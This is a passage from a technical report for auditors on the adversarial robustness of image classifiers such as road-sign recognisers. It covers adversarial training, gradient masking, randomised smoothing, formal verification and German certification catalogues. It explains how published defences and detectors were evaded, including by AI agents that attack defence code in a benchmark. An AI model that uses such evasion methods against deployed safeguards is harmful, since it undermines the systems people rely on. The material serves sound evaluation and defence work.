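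A certifier cannot apply these figures to a product, because they come from an easy task that researchers have worked on for years. Results on harder tasks are lower. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy in mid-2024 was 42.67% before *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) improved on it. If a supplier reports 95% for a road-sign classifier under a comparable budget, an auditor should look closely at the attack used in the test, although the task may be easier because signs are designed to look different from each other.

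### How far more computing would help

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether developers could close the remaining gap by simply training larger models on more data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images, then fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For generated images as good as real ones, it reads

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

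where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters and images. The last one, E, does not, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formula was useful well below that ceiling. It indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it. With the same amount of computation, a model of 79 million parameters did about one percentage point better than the old one of 267 million. The record of 73.71% took more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many, which would occupy 25,000 high-end processors for about 3,000 years. An estimate so far beyond the data could easily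 be wrong by a large factor, but even a thousandfold error would leave the target out of reach for a maker of driver-assistance software. More hardware alone probably won't bring it within reach, though better training methods might.

To find out why the ceiling is below 100%, three members of the research team examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best model misclassified. Many no longer matched their labels, and the researchers, using answers from GPT-4 as an aid, classed 727 as invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. If people correctly classified every image that the model got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the formula.

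Although three colleagues are a small sample and the images are tiny, the result affects how an assessor should set a pass mark. A budget of 8/255 is hard to notice on most images, but an attack on a robust model tends to alter features that people also rely on, and some of the model's "errors" are reasonable readings of a changed picture. Leaving out the invalid images raises the best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. An assessor should therefore check that people can still recognise the attacked inputs before counting every wrong answer against the component.

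### What adversarial training costs and what it leaves open

Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. On the RobustBench list, a WideResNet-28-10 network with ordinary training has 94.78% accuracy on these images (clean accuracy). The most robust adversarially trained model of the same design has 92.16% clean accuracy and 67.73% robust accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes a modest loss of clean accuracy as a common trade-off.

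Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. The robust model loses 2.62 points on unaltered inputs and gains 67.73 points on altered ones, so the loss and gain balance when an attacker alters about 3.7% of inputs, or one in 27. A car that passes thousands of clean signs for every altered one would misread more signs with the robust model. A developer could still prefer the robust model, because an attacker chooses the sign where a mistake does most harm, but an auditor should see that reasoning.

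Training also takes longer. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Faster methods use fewer attack steps or reuse calculations, but some that do well at a small budget fail badly at larger ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for one such method, FreeAT, on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 40.23% at the smallest of four budgets, 28.04% at the next, and zero at the two largest. On CIFAR-100, a one-step method scored 22.68% at the smallest budget, against 23.78% for ten-step training, but at the largest it scored zero while ten-step training scored 4.13%.

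The most serious limit for a certifier is that protection against one kind of change may not extend to others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this among the main weaknesses of adversarial training, together with poor scaling to large models. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a model with ordinary training correctly classified 74.4% of images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly classified only 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. This result is relevant to developers of road vehicles, although fog is an unusually bad case. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training does help on average across the set of natural disturbances that includes fog.

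Other kinds of deliberate change cause similar problems. Talluri describes a benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the worst attack for each model, robust accuracy was below random guessing, even for models whose average had improved. The strongest settings may exceed anything a product has to withstand, so some robust models may still be useful. But the result shows that an ℓ∞ figure cannot replace a test with stickers like those of Eykholt and colleagues.

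### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

While adversarial training improved slowly, many researchers proposed defences that seemed to achieve more with less computation. An early one was defensive distillation, in which the developer trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the plain labels. It appeared to stop the attacks of the time, but in 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated it with a new attack that used more careful optimisation to search for a harmful change.

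They turned to detectors next. A detector does not try to classify an attacked image correctly, only to recognise and reject it, which sounds easier. In 2017, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods that they examined. The weakness is easy to see once the attacker knows about the detector. If d(x) is a score for how suspicious an image looks, the attacker can search for a δ that maximises

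L(f(x + δ; θ), y) − λ · d(x + δ),

where λ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding detection. The attacker now has to fool two models with one change, which may need more of the budget but is often possible. A developer who tests a detector only on images made without this second term is testing it against an attacker who has never heard of it.

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had accepted that year. Seven depended on disrupting the attacker's gradient, and the researchers found ways round all seven. Specialists had designed these defences, and peer review had not caught the problem.

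By then researchers knew that they had to test defences with adaptive attacks, but in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen more defences, all published since 2018. Some developers had designed their own adaptive attacks, but these were too weak. Developers who have spent months on a defence may not be the best people to break it, and they have less reason to keep trying once its measured robustness looks good. An auditor should therefore ask whether the defence was tested with an adaptive attack and who designed that attack.

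Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective. They also say that researchers generally do not consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to break eight, ten or thirteen at once. A defence left out of these papers can go for years without a serious attack, so a supplier who says that no attack on its method has been published tells the auditor very little.

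### Gradient masking

The most common reason for these failures is gradient masking. The defence hides the gradient information that an attacker uses to find inputs that fool the model, but those inputs still exist within the budget. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and the developer may mistake their failure for robustness.

Defensive distillation, for example, can reduce the gradient that an attack follows to zero. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 10, the wrong one gets a probability of about 0.000045, and the gradient of the loss is of similar size. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign can still work with a gradient that small. During distillation, the developer divides the scores by a number called the temperature, say 20, before converting them, and the network learns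 to produce larger scores to compensate. The developer removes the division when the network is put into use, so the lead of 10 becomes a lead of 200 and the probability of the wrong class falls to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is also zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

Multiplying both scores by 20 doesn't change which is larger, so the same images still fool the classifier. An attacker can recover the direction in which to change the image by working with the raw scores or by dividing the scores by 20.

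Other defences mask the gradient by rounding the pixel values to a few levels. This makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. Others add randomness, so that the gradient's direction differs each time the attacker computes it. Attackers can often replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, or average the gradient over many random runs. RobustBench excludes such models from its standard test, which generally requires entries to have non-zero gradients, produce the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop during inference. Croce and colleagues explain that defences outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, although they make an exception for defences with mathematical guarantees.

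Masking can also happen by accident. Talluri cites work showing that TRADES, the training loss described above, masks gradients under some combinations of settings. A developer could therefore follow a respected method in good faith and still overstate the model's robustness.

Two results above the 73.71% record show how hard this makes comparison. Amini and colleagues took adversarially trained models and added an operation that replaces internal values close to their average with that average. They reported that this raised the best model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. RobustBench now lists the modified model at 73.10%, slightly below the original. It lists a second modified model at 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without the operation. No reason for the lower figures is listed on the leaderboard. But Amini and colleagues mention that the operation returns a zero gradient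 for values near the average, which they treated as an obstacle to training. A zero gradient would also hinder a gradient attack, so masking is a plausible explanation.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a randomised model that had no adversarial training. The researchers used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models and averaged the gradient over 20 runs. RobustBench doesn't allow randomness, so this result and the record of 73.71% come from different tests. An auditor would also want to see whether the figure holds with more runs. Talluri recommends at least 50 for defences that use an image generator to clean the input, because the reported robustness of those defences collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

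An auditor can look for signs of masking without understanding the defence in detail:

- An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step.
- An attacker who knows the parameters should do at least as well as one who sees only the outputs, since the first can always ignore the extra knowledge.
- Robust accuracy should fall as the budget grows. Once the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, the model can only guess.

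If the results in a test report break any of these three patterns, the attack has probably failed for technical reasons and the reported robust accuracy is too high. The figure can still be wrong even if the results fit all three.

### Agents that break published defences

A strong adaptive attack used to need an expert's time. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a person attacking an image defence usually studied it, wrote code to attack it, and ran the code to search for inputs that defeated it. AI agents can now do part of the expert's work.

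Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well AI agents can break defences against adversarial attacks. They collected 51 working implementations of defences from 46 research papers and added 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must produce attacked versions of the images within that budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the attacked images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

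In the version that Carlini and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in July 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the research implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research implementations, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%. An earlier version from March reported 21% for the best single model.

The defences that survived were not necessarily robust. In the March tests, the best agent could not get 20 of the 51 implementations to run in the form it needed. No agent broke any of the 16 that used an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Outdated code slows an attacker but offers no lasting protection. The results may also overstate the agents' ability, because some of the defences already had published attacks that the models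 could have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate.

In March 2025, an attempt on one defence cost only $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model. Models have become much better at programming since then, so 37% is probably a low estimate of what agents can do now.

Later work has gone beyond rerunning known attacks. *ARMOR* (2026) argues that fixed attack suites always run the same sequence and cannot adapt to the image. It uses language models to adjust three established image attacks and blend their results separately for each image, and reports better transfer between different model designs. In related work on language models, a coding agent started from published attacks and developed new algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

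Cheap attacks shorten the time for which certifiers can trust a robust accuracy figure. A certificate may run for years, and in the past an unusual defence might have lasted that long because no expert took an interest in it. If an attempt costs a few dollars, an attacker can try every certified product and try again whenever a better model appears. The attacker still needs access to the component or a good copy of it, so secrecy delays attacks somewhat, though adversarial inputs that transfer between models limit the delay.

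Results for adversarially trained models have tended to change little when researchers improved the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues note that an ordinary multi-step attack usually gives a robust accuracy only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does. A defence that depends on gradient masking can drop from a high robust accuracy to almost zero in a day. The RobustBench table of late 2020 included four published defences with clean accuracies of about 90% but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. A certifier could reasonably allow a longer interval between re-tests for a plain adversarially trained model than for one with a new and complicated defence.

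Certifiers can also use the agents. An assessor who could not hire a specialist for every product can now run several agents against each one, keep the attack code, and rerun it after an update. If the agents fail to break a product, the assessor should read their logs to check that they managed to install the software and test it.

### What a test report must include

The choice of attack can change the result by more than the choice of defence, so a supplier could truthfully report several different figures for the same model on a data sheet. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with a defence called FTA2C. Its robust accuracy was 60.44% against the one-step fast gradient sign method, 52.70% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent and 51.07% against 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 49.73%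 when the researchers counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack in their basic set, and to 48.10% under AutoAttack.

Before an auditor accepts a robust accuracy as evidence, the test report should therefore contain at least the following:

1. The threat model, with the distance measure, the budget and the attacker's knowledge, and the clean accuracy on the same test images.
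2. A multi-step gradient attack with full access to the parameters, and with enough steps and restarts that adding more no longer lowers the result much.
3. AutoAttack or a comparable suite that includes at least one attack without gradients.
4. An adaptive attack on the complete component, including any detector, pre-processing and post-processing. Someone other than the developer should design it, with access to the code. Attempts by AI agents can supplement this work.
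5. Results at several budgets, up to one at which the model can only guess, so that the auditor can check for masking.
6. For a defence that uses randomness, gradients averaged over enough runs that further runs make no difference.
7. Separate tests for other changes that an attacker could make in the intended use, such as stickers on a sign.
8. The date, the software versions and the attack code, so that another tester can repeat the work later.

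The headline figure should count an input as correct only if the model's output stays correct under every attack within the same threat model. Averaging over attacks would let a developer raise the figure by including weak ones.

How serious it is for a report to lack an adaptive attack depends on the defence. If the component is an adversarially trained network that meets RobustBench's three conditions, the standard suite usually gives a good estimate, and an auditor might accept the report for a low-risk use. Croce and colleagues defend their leaderboard on similar grounds, though they welcome adaptive attacks that lower its figures. If the component has a detector, an image cleaner or a random element, the auditor should give no credit for the robust accuracy without an adaptive attack, because such defences have failed too often when tested with one.

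## Randomised smoothing: a provable guarantee and what it covers

Attacks can only put an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. Some defences instead come with a mathematical proof that holds against every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented. Randomised smoothing is the most widely used of the methods that give such a guarantee with high probability, mainly because it works with large image classifiers. However, it covers only changes far smaller than a sticker on a road sign.

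### Two meanings of "certified"

Researchers call a model's output on a particular input certified if they have proved that the output stays the same for every change to that input up to a given distance, called the certified radius. A certifier uses "certified" for a finding about a whole product.

*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) shows how much wider the certifier's task is. The white paper came from a workshop organised by Germany's cybersecurity agency, the association of German technical inspection companies and a Fraunhofer institute. It proposes a "Certification Readiness Matrix" that pairs seven aspects, such as security, safety and traceability, with the phases of an AI system's life and with its embedding in an organisation and the physical world. A certified radius would be evidence only on security, in the phase when the developer evaluates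 the trained model.

Confusing the two meanings can do harm. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the word "certified" suggests an absolute improvement in security, and that a company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protection. They warn that this could result in "security theater".

### From noisy copies to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every value in each copy, runs f on all of them, and returns the class that f outputs most often. The developer chooses the standard deviation of the noise, σ.

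To certify the answer for one image, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Run f on a small set of noisy copies, 100 in the experiments, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on a much larger set of new copies, usually 100,000, and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability that f returns the candidate. The experiments allowed at most a 0.1% chance that the bound was too high.
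4. If p is above ½, report the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f returns "stop" for 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies of a stop sign. The lower bound is then about 0.9, and R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. The smoothed classifier will return "stop" for every altered version of this image at an ℓ2 distance below 0.64, regardless of how the attacker found the change or how much they know about the model.

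The smoothed classifier g adds noise whenever it classifies an image, and the guarantee applies to the vote over the noisy copies. This is consistent with the earlier result that training on noise gives almost no protection, because that result concerned noise added only during training. Cohen and colleagues also train f on noisy images, but only because f would otherwise classify them poorly.

### Why the guarantee holds

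When an attacker changes the image x to x + δ, the noisy copies are centred on x + δ instead of x. If δ is small compared with the noise, the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so the classifier f receives much the same images as before and the vote cannot change much.

The proof makes this exact by looking for the worst case. Many different classifiers would return "stop" with probability p around the original image, and the proof identifies the one that returns it least often around the altered image. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all of its wrong answers on the side towards which the attacker moves the image. Its probability of returning "stop" for the altered image is

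Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original image. The probability of "stop" falls from 90% to 74% if the attacker moves the image by 0.32, and to 50% at 0.64. With any other classifier that has the same p, the probability at each distance is at least as high, so moving the image by less than 0.64 cannot change the vote.

The argument assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to a network of any size. But nobody can prove a larger radius from the same probabilities without knowing more about f, because the worst classifier with those probabilities fails just beyond R. A developer can increase σ to get a larger radius, but the noise then hides more of the image. Testing more noisy copies increases the radius only slowly. Even if all 100,000 copies gave the same class, the radius could not exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the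 example.

### How small the radius is

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a distance of 0.64 evenly across them, each value changes by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half of one grey level out of 255. The guarantee does not cover turning a single pixel from black to white, because that changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73.

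A sticker that covers 2% of the image and changes each value there by half the brightness range puts the image at a distance of about 27 from the original, more than 40 times the certified radius. To certify that distance with 100,000 runs, the developer would need noise with a standard deviation of about seven times the full brightness range, and no classifier could recognise a sign through it. Smoothing of this kind therefore gives no assurance against the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues.

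Most of the changes allowed by the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 also lie outside the radius. An attacker who changes every pixel value by the full budget moves an image of this size an ℓ2 distance of about 12. Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for converting a radius from one distance measure to another and warn that a mismatch can create a false sense of security. An auditor should convert the radius before comparing it with the supplier's threat model. The proof does not cover changes beyond the radius, though they will not necessarily fool the classifier.

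### Certified accuracy on ImageNet, 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the tester can prove at least that radius. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is the usual test for large models. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results with an ordinary 50-layer network:

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
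|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

They certified a sample of 500 images, so the 49% has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way.

Much of the later progress came from classifying noisy images more accurately. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise before passing images to an existing classifier. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, and accuracy without attack was 82.8%. At the largest radius reported, certified accuracy was only 13.1%.

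With a single noise level for all images, a developer can't get good results at small radii and still certify images at large ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose the noise level σ for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, because an attacker could otherwise change the choice of σ. On ImageNet, this improved certified accuracy by a relative 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but inference took about 60% more computation.

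Another approach avoids noise by limiting how fast the network's output can change. If a score changes by at most K for each unit of distance, an input that scores s above the threshold has a certified radius of s/K. For the earlier linear stop-sign detector, with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, K is 0.55, so a sign that scores 0.5 above the threshold has a radius of 0.90. For a deep network, the tester can multiply the limits of all the layers, but the product is usually so large that the radius is too small to be useful. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore built a network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. They scaled it to between one and two billion parameters and improved ImageNet certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier models of this type. Unlike randomised smoothing, this method gives a guarantee without a 0.1% chance of error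 and doesn't need thousands of runs.

### Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification is an attempt to prove a property of an unmodified network, for example that no change within an ℓ∞ budget alters the label of a given image. The simplest technique is interval bound propagation. The tool takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel and computes the resulting range for every unit in the first layer, then the next, up to the output. For an image labelled "stop", the property holds if the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest possible score for every other class.

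The ranges are often too wide. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit computes x and another computes 1 − x. Their sum is always 1, but a tool that tracks only the ranges gives bounds of 0.8 and 1.2. Better tools track how each unit depends on the input. If the result is still inconclusive, they use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, such as a unit being switched on or off, and bounds each case separately. Some tools also pass small networks to general-purpose mathematical solvers. A tool can produce a proof or a counterexample, or reach its time limit without an answer.

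Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 tools on standard hardware. As in the previous year, the best ones combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The table gives the result of the best tool on five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
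|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300-neuron networks | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ImageNet, network with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs, three networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Network size is a poor guide to what a tool can prove, because some of the properties in the ImageNet result, which looks the most impressive, allow changes to only one pixel.

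The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to cars. The networks restrict weights to +1 and −1 to save power, and the best one classifies 96% of German test signs correctly. The properties cover nine images at ℓ∞ budgets from 1 to 15, and no tool proved any of them. The 36 counterexamples are still useful to an auditor because each is a specific input on which the component fails.

Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. The competition included CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easier to verify. At a budget of 8/255, the best of these had a certified accuracy of 35.49% and an accuracy without attack of 57.19%. The adversarially trained record holder is far more accurate both with and without an attack, but its accuracy under attack has not been proven.

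A proof and an attack together give lower and upper bounds on a single model's true robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under the AutoAttack suite can never be below certified accuracy. Unfinished proofs also give bounds. For one network in the competition, at a budget of 2/255, the verifier proved 60.28% of test images robust and timed out on another 14.33% after 1,000 seconds each. If the verifier made no mistakes, the true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

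That condition matters because verifiers are software and have bugs. The organisers penalised one early-stage tool 955 times, another 94 times and the winner once, for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. It is easy to check a counterexample by running the network on it, but hard to check a claim that none exists. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that other software can check. Until such proofs are standard, an auditor who relies on a verifier should at least repeat the verification with a second one.

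### Defences certified against patches

Other researchers have developed guarantees against attacks more like the sticker, where the attacker can put anything in one small area of the image but cannot change the rest. The best-known defence, PatchCleanser, masks parts of the image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to German road signs, against a square patch covering 2.4% of the pixels.

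The defence uses 36 overlapping masks, arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever the attacker places it. The classifier labels the image once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, the defence outputs that label. If some disagree with the majority, the defence adds second masks, one at a time, to each masked image that received a minority label. It outputs a minority label only if that label stays the same under all the second masks. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label.

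The guarantee applies to an image if the classifier recognises the clean sign under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. When a mask hides the patch, the masked image is identical to the clean sign under the same mask, so the classifier gives the correct label whatever second mask the defence adds. A wrong label cannot survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the correct label.

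*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, with 83.9% accuracy on clean images. On road signs with normally trained classifiers, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of the images. A mask large enough to cover the patch can also hide the number on a speed-limit sign, and with one of the classifiers they could certify none of the 651 speed-limit images.

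They then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the same masks. This raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for a larger one. With the defence, the larger network classified 93.7% of clean signs correctly, compared with 99.2% for an undefended, normally trained network. It classified 85.7% correctly when the researchers added adversarial patches, but they had designed those patches to fool the network without the defence. An adaptive attack could lower that figure towards 60.0%, but not below it on the same images.

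This is much better evidence about stickers than a radius of 0.64, but the guarantee covers only a single square patch of limited size, and Eykholt and colleagues placed several stickers on one sign. Saxena and colleagues also added their patches digitally to images of signs, so their result does not cover the step of finding the sign in a camera frame.

### What an auditor can do with the guarantee

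An auditor can treat certified accuracy as a lower bound on robust accuracy for the test images and the stated threat model. The bound does not depend on testing with adaptive attacks and stays valid as attacks improve, which makes it unusually durable evidence for a product certificate that runs for years. The auditor still has to judge whether the test images represent the intended use and whether a real attacker would stay within the threat model's perturbation limit.

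The guarantee also covers only the specific smoothed classifier that the developer certified, which adds noise and takes a vote. The certified accuracy no longer applies if the developer then installs the underlying network without the noise to save time, or updates the network's parameters.

A car cannot use a certified radius to find out whether someone has tampered with a sign. An auditor knows the correct label during a test, but a car on the road has no correct label to check against. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius shows only how far the input is from a change of label, and a wrong label can have a radius too. If a classifier answered "stop" for 75% of the noisy copies of any image, then with σ = 0.5 every image would have a certified radius of about 0.34, including images of speed-limit signs. *MRCert* (2026), which proposes a patch defence for use after deployment, likewise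 warns that attackers can create inputs that a defence misclassifies and still certifies. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use the radii to guide their search, so a supplier should not show the radii to untrusted users.

Certification is fast enough for an audit but too slow to run on every frame in a moving car. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics card, so 1,000 photographs would take about 31 hours. Newer hardware and methods are faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network. An auditor should check that the guarantee allows for the error in that approximation.

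In operation, the smoothed classifier needs fewer runs if it only has to choose a label. With 100 runs, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 runs, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie, even with a change inside the certified radius. The rest of the car then needs a safe response, such as using the speed limit from a map, and the auditor has to test that response separately because the proof covers only the classifier.

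## The Fraunhofer rule: reliability first, security for what remains

Neither adversarial training nor randomised smoothing stops every attack, so a certifier has to decide who is responsible for the attacks that get past the component. Under the rule that Cremers and colleagues proposed in their 2019 white paper, an auditor first assesses the component's own defences under reliability. If those defences are not enough, the rest of the application has to handle the attack, and an auditor assesses that under security.

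The white paper came from a project in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers from Fraunhofer IAIS and the universities of Bonn and Cologne were planning a certificate for AI applications. Accredited inspectors would assess applications using an audit catalogue, which the project was drafting with Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI.

### Six audit areas and one rule

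Cremers and colleagues attach a question to each of their six audit areas:

- **Autonomy and control:** Can people use the application effectively while still making their own decisions?
- **Fairness:** Does it treat everyone concerned fairly?
- **Transparency:** Can people understand how it works and what it decides?
- **Reliability:** Does it work reliably, and is it robust?
- **Security:** Does it have protection against attacks, accidents and errors?
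- **Data protection:** Does it protect privacy and other sensitive information?

Fraunhofer's assessment areas were chosen so that, as far as possible, a specialist could assess each one separately. A data protection lawyer, for example, doesn't need to know how to attack a neural network. Adversarial attacks fit this plan less well, because they concern both reliability and security.

The rule assigns a countermeasure to reliability or security according to where it is applied, regardless of the attacker's intent. Cremers and colleagues treat an adversarial attack as one possible cause of a function failure, in which the component no longer does its job. Measures inside the component that counter the cause belong to reliability. Where these cannot fully prevent the failure, measures in the surrounding application take over, and these belong to security. For example, if stickers make a car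 misread a stop sign, adversarial training of the classifier is a reliability measure, and checking the result against a map is a security measure.

The white paper gives little argument for this order, but there are good reasons for it. Only someone who can retrain the model can change what it has learned. If security came first, a developer could deliver a model with a robust accuracy of zero and rely on monitors to catch its mistakes. But few components would pass if they had to rely on reliability alone, since even the best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard misclassifies more than a quarter of attacked images. Article 15 of the EU AI Act similarly distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity.

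### How the AI Assessment Catalog applies the rule

The project planned to publish the audit catalogue in early 2020. The German version appeared in July 2021 and the English translation in January 2023, as the *AI Assessment Catalog* by Poretschkin and colleagues. The catalogue has about 160 pages and covers machine-learning applications.

According to a Fraunhofer IAIS press release (2025), the catalogue has become a kind of gold standard in Germany, and many companies use it. That is the publisher's own view, and Fraunhofer IAIS also offers companies advice on assessments, according to its *AI Assessment Catalog* web page. But Meyer-Vitali (2025), in *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung*, also lists the catalogue among the important sources in the field. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) describes it as the most comprehensive guideline of its kind, but warns that its size can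 make it cumbersome to use. It adds that a developer who wants to check all the measures for data has to consult all six areas.

In the catalogue, the security area becomes the "safety and security" dimension. For each dimension, the developer or assessor first rates the potential damage from a failure as low, medium or high. If the rating is medium or high, they analyse the risks, set objectives, choose criteria for judging whether the application meets them, and document the measures taken. They must then argue that the measures are sufficient.

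Each dimension consists of several risk areas. Four of them matter most for adversarial attacks:

| Dimension | Risk area | What the assessor examines | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Robustness | Whether the component processes disturbed inputs correctly | Adversarial training, attack tests |
| Reliability | Intercepting errors at model level | Whether the component detects inputs that it cannot be expected to handle | Detection of unfamiliar data, uncertainty estimates |
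| Safety and security | Functional safety | Whether the application prevents harm when the component fails | Plausibility checks, redundant sensors, emergency stop |
| Safety and security | Integrity and availability | Whether attackers can get at the model, its data or its interface | Encryption, access control, limits on queries |

### The application boundary

The application boundary separates robustness from the interception of errors. Poretschkin and colleagues define it as the level of disturbance up to which the component should process inputs correctly. Beyond it, the application only has to detect the problematic input and respond safely.

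To set the boundary, the developer lists the disturbances that could occur in use, estimates how often each will occur and how strong it will be, and works out what damage a wrong output could do. The catalogue's examples include adversarial inputs, which it describes as especially relevant for applications that the public can reach, such as a free online service or a surveillance camera. Where possible, the developer then expresses the boundary as a number. For pedestrian detection, this could be the share of a person's body that something else hides from the camera.

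The developer can also set different targets for different levels of disturbance. The maker of a sign-recognition system might promise 95% accuracy when stickers cover up to 2% of a sign and 80% when they cover up to 5%, and treat larger stickers as outside the boundary. (These figures are invented.)

Such a boundary suits natural disturbances better than attacks. A component that can read signs in thick fog can usually read them in thin fog too, so one number describes its limit fairly well. The size of a change is much less informative for attacks, because a change computed by an attacker does far more damage than random noise of the same size. The developer therefore needs a separate boundary for each type of attack, which should specify what the attacker knows. The catalogue allows this because it requires a performance target for each type of disturbance.

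Attacks also cause difficulties beyond the boundary. A detector can reasonably learn to recognise a language that a voice assistant does not support, one of the catalogue's examples. But an attacker who knows about the detector can design an input to evade it, as Carlini and Wagner showed. A detector's success on unfamiliar data is therefore poor evidence that it will catch an attack.

### Evidence about the component

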